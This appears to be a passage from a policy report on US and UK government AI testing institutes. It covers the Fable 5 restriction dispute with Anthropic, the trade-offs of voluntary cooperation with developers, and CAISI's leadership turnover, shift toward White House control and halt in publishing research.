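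Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that independent checks weaken when laboratories police themselves and the government's role in testing stays unclear. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked in the same article what government testers are for if the largest companies also set up their own evaluations and hire outside firms. One answer is that CAISI and UK AISI have done work that an ordinary contractor might find difficult, such as comparing attacks across competing companies' models. But a contractor could also find an exploit chain, and it would depend on the company's goodwill as the institutes do.

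One argument for cooperation is that it gives testers things that an order could not easily extract, such as the test configurations that OpenAI built for UK AISI. An official with legal powers can demand a document or access to a model, but cannot as easily make engineers explain why a safeguard failed. OpenAI also says that the government learns from the work and can turn the lessons into good practice for the whole industry. The Fable 5 case gives some support to the argument for cooperation. According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic complained in June that it had not received detailed written reasons for the government's position. UK AISI, by contrast, gave OpenAI detailed reports that its engineers could act on.

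The same case shows that cooperation is not always entirely voluntary. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing power for their research. Anthropic had already worked with the government for nearly two years before that, but having its main product offline for 18 days gave it a strong incentive to offer more. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

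OpenAI's argument is convincing about finding and repairing flaws, but much less so about releases. The company and the institute both want flaws fixed, and a repair usually costs little compared with the damage it prevents. But a company can lose customers and revenue by delaying a release, while much of the harm from an insecure agent falls on its users and on strangers who receive phishing emails from the users' accounts. An institute that relies on the company's goodwill is poorly placed to insist on a delay.

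A company can cooperate on the technical work without controlling everything else. A law could require developers to submit new agents for testing and let the institute publish the number of trials and the success rate once a flaw is fixed, while leaving the daily work to engineers on both sides. Anthropic itself wants the rules "codified in strong regulation" that applies equally to all leading developers. Such a law would need a clear threshold for intervention. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, criticised the Fable 5 restrictions as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. He had considered the Biden administration's proposed rules flawed and too complex, but at least predictable.

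### CAISI's leadership and independence

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and dismissed him within days, according to AP. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, became acting director, the Financial Express reported. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

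Control of CAISI has moved towards the White House. The Information reported on 12 October, according to CNA's summary, that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to both men. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

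AP reported on 8 November, citing two anonymous former government officials, that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics told AP that politicians might change or soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Both predictions could come true. The decision to restrict Fable 5 came from high in the government, so a finding that reaches the White House quickly has a better chance of affecting a release. But the same officials want American companies to win the race with China, so they would have a motive to play down a serious flaw in an American agent. Companies may also hesitate to share details of unrepaired flaws with an office whose aims and staff change every few months. OpenAI, at least, still sees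 value in CAISI, and by August it had asked policymakers to give the office more money and support.

CAISI has also lost staff, which matters because red-teaming depends heavily on individual skill. Its small budget makes it hard to replace skilled attackers when AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

According to AP, CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped. The halt cannot have been complete, since CAISI co-wrote the October guidance and NIST gave its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that month. A developer can still fix a flaw that CAISI reports privately. But if the results stay private, companies choosing an agent cannot consider them, other developers cannot check their own products for the same flaw, and outsiders cannot tell whether a finding changed anything.
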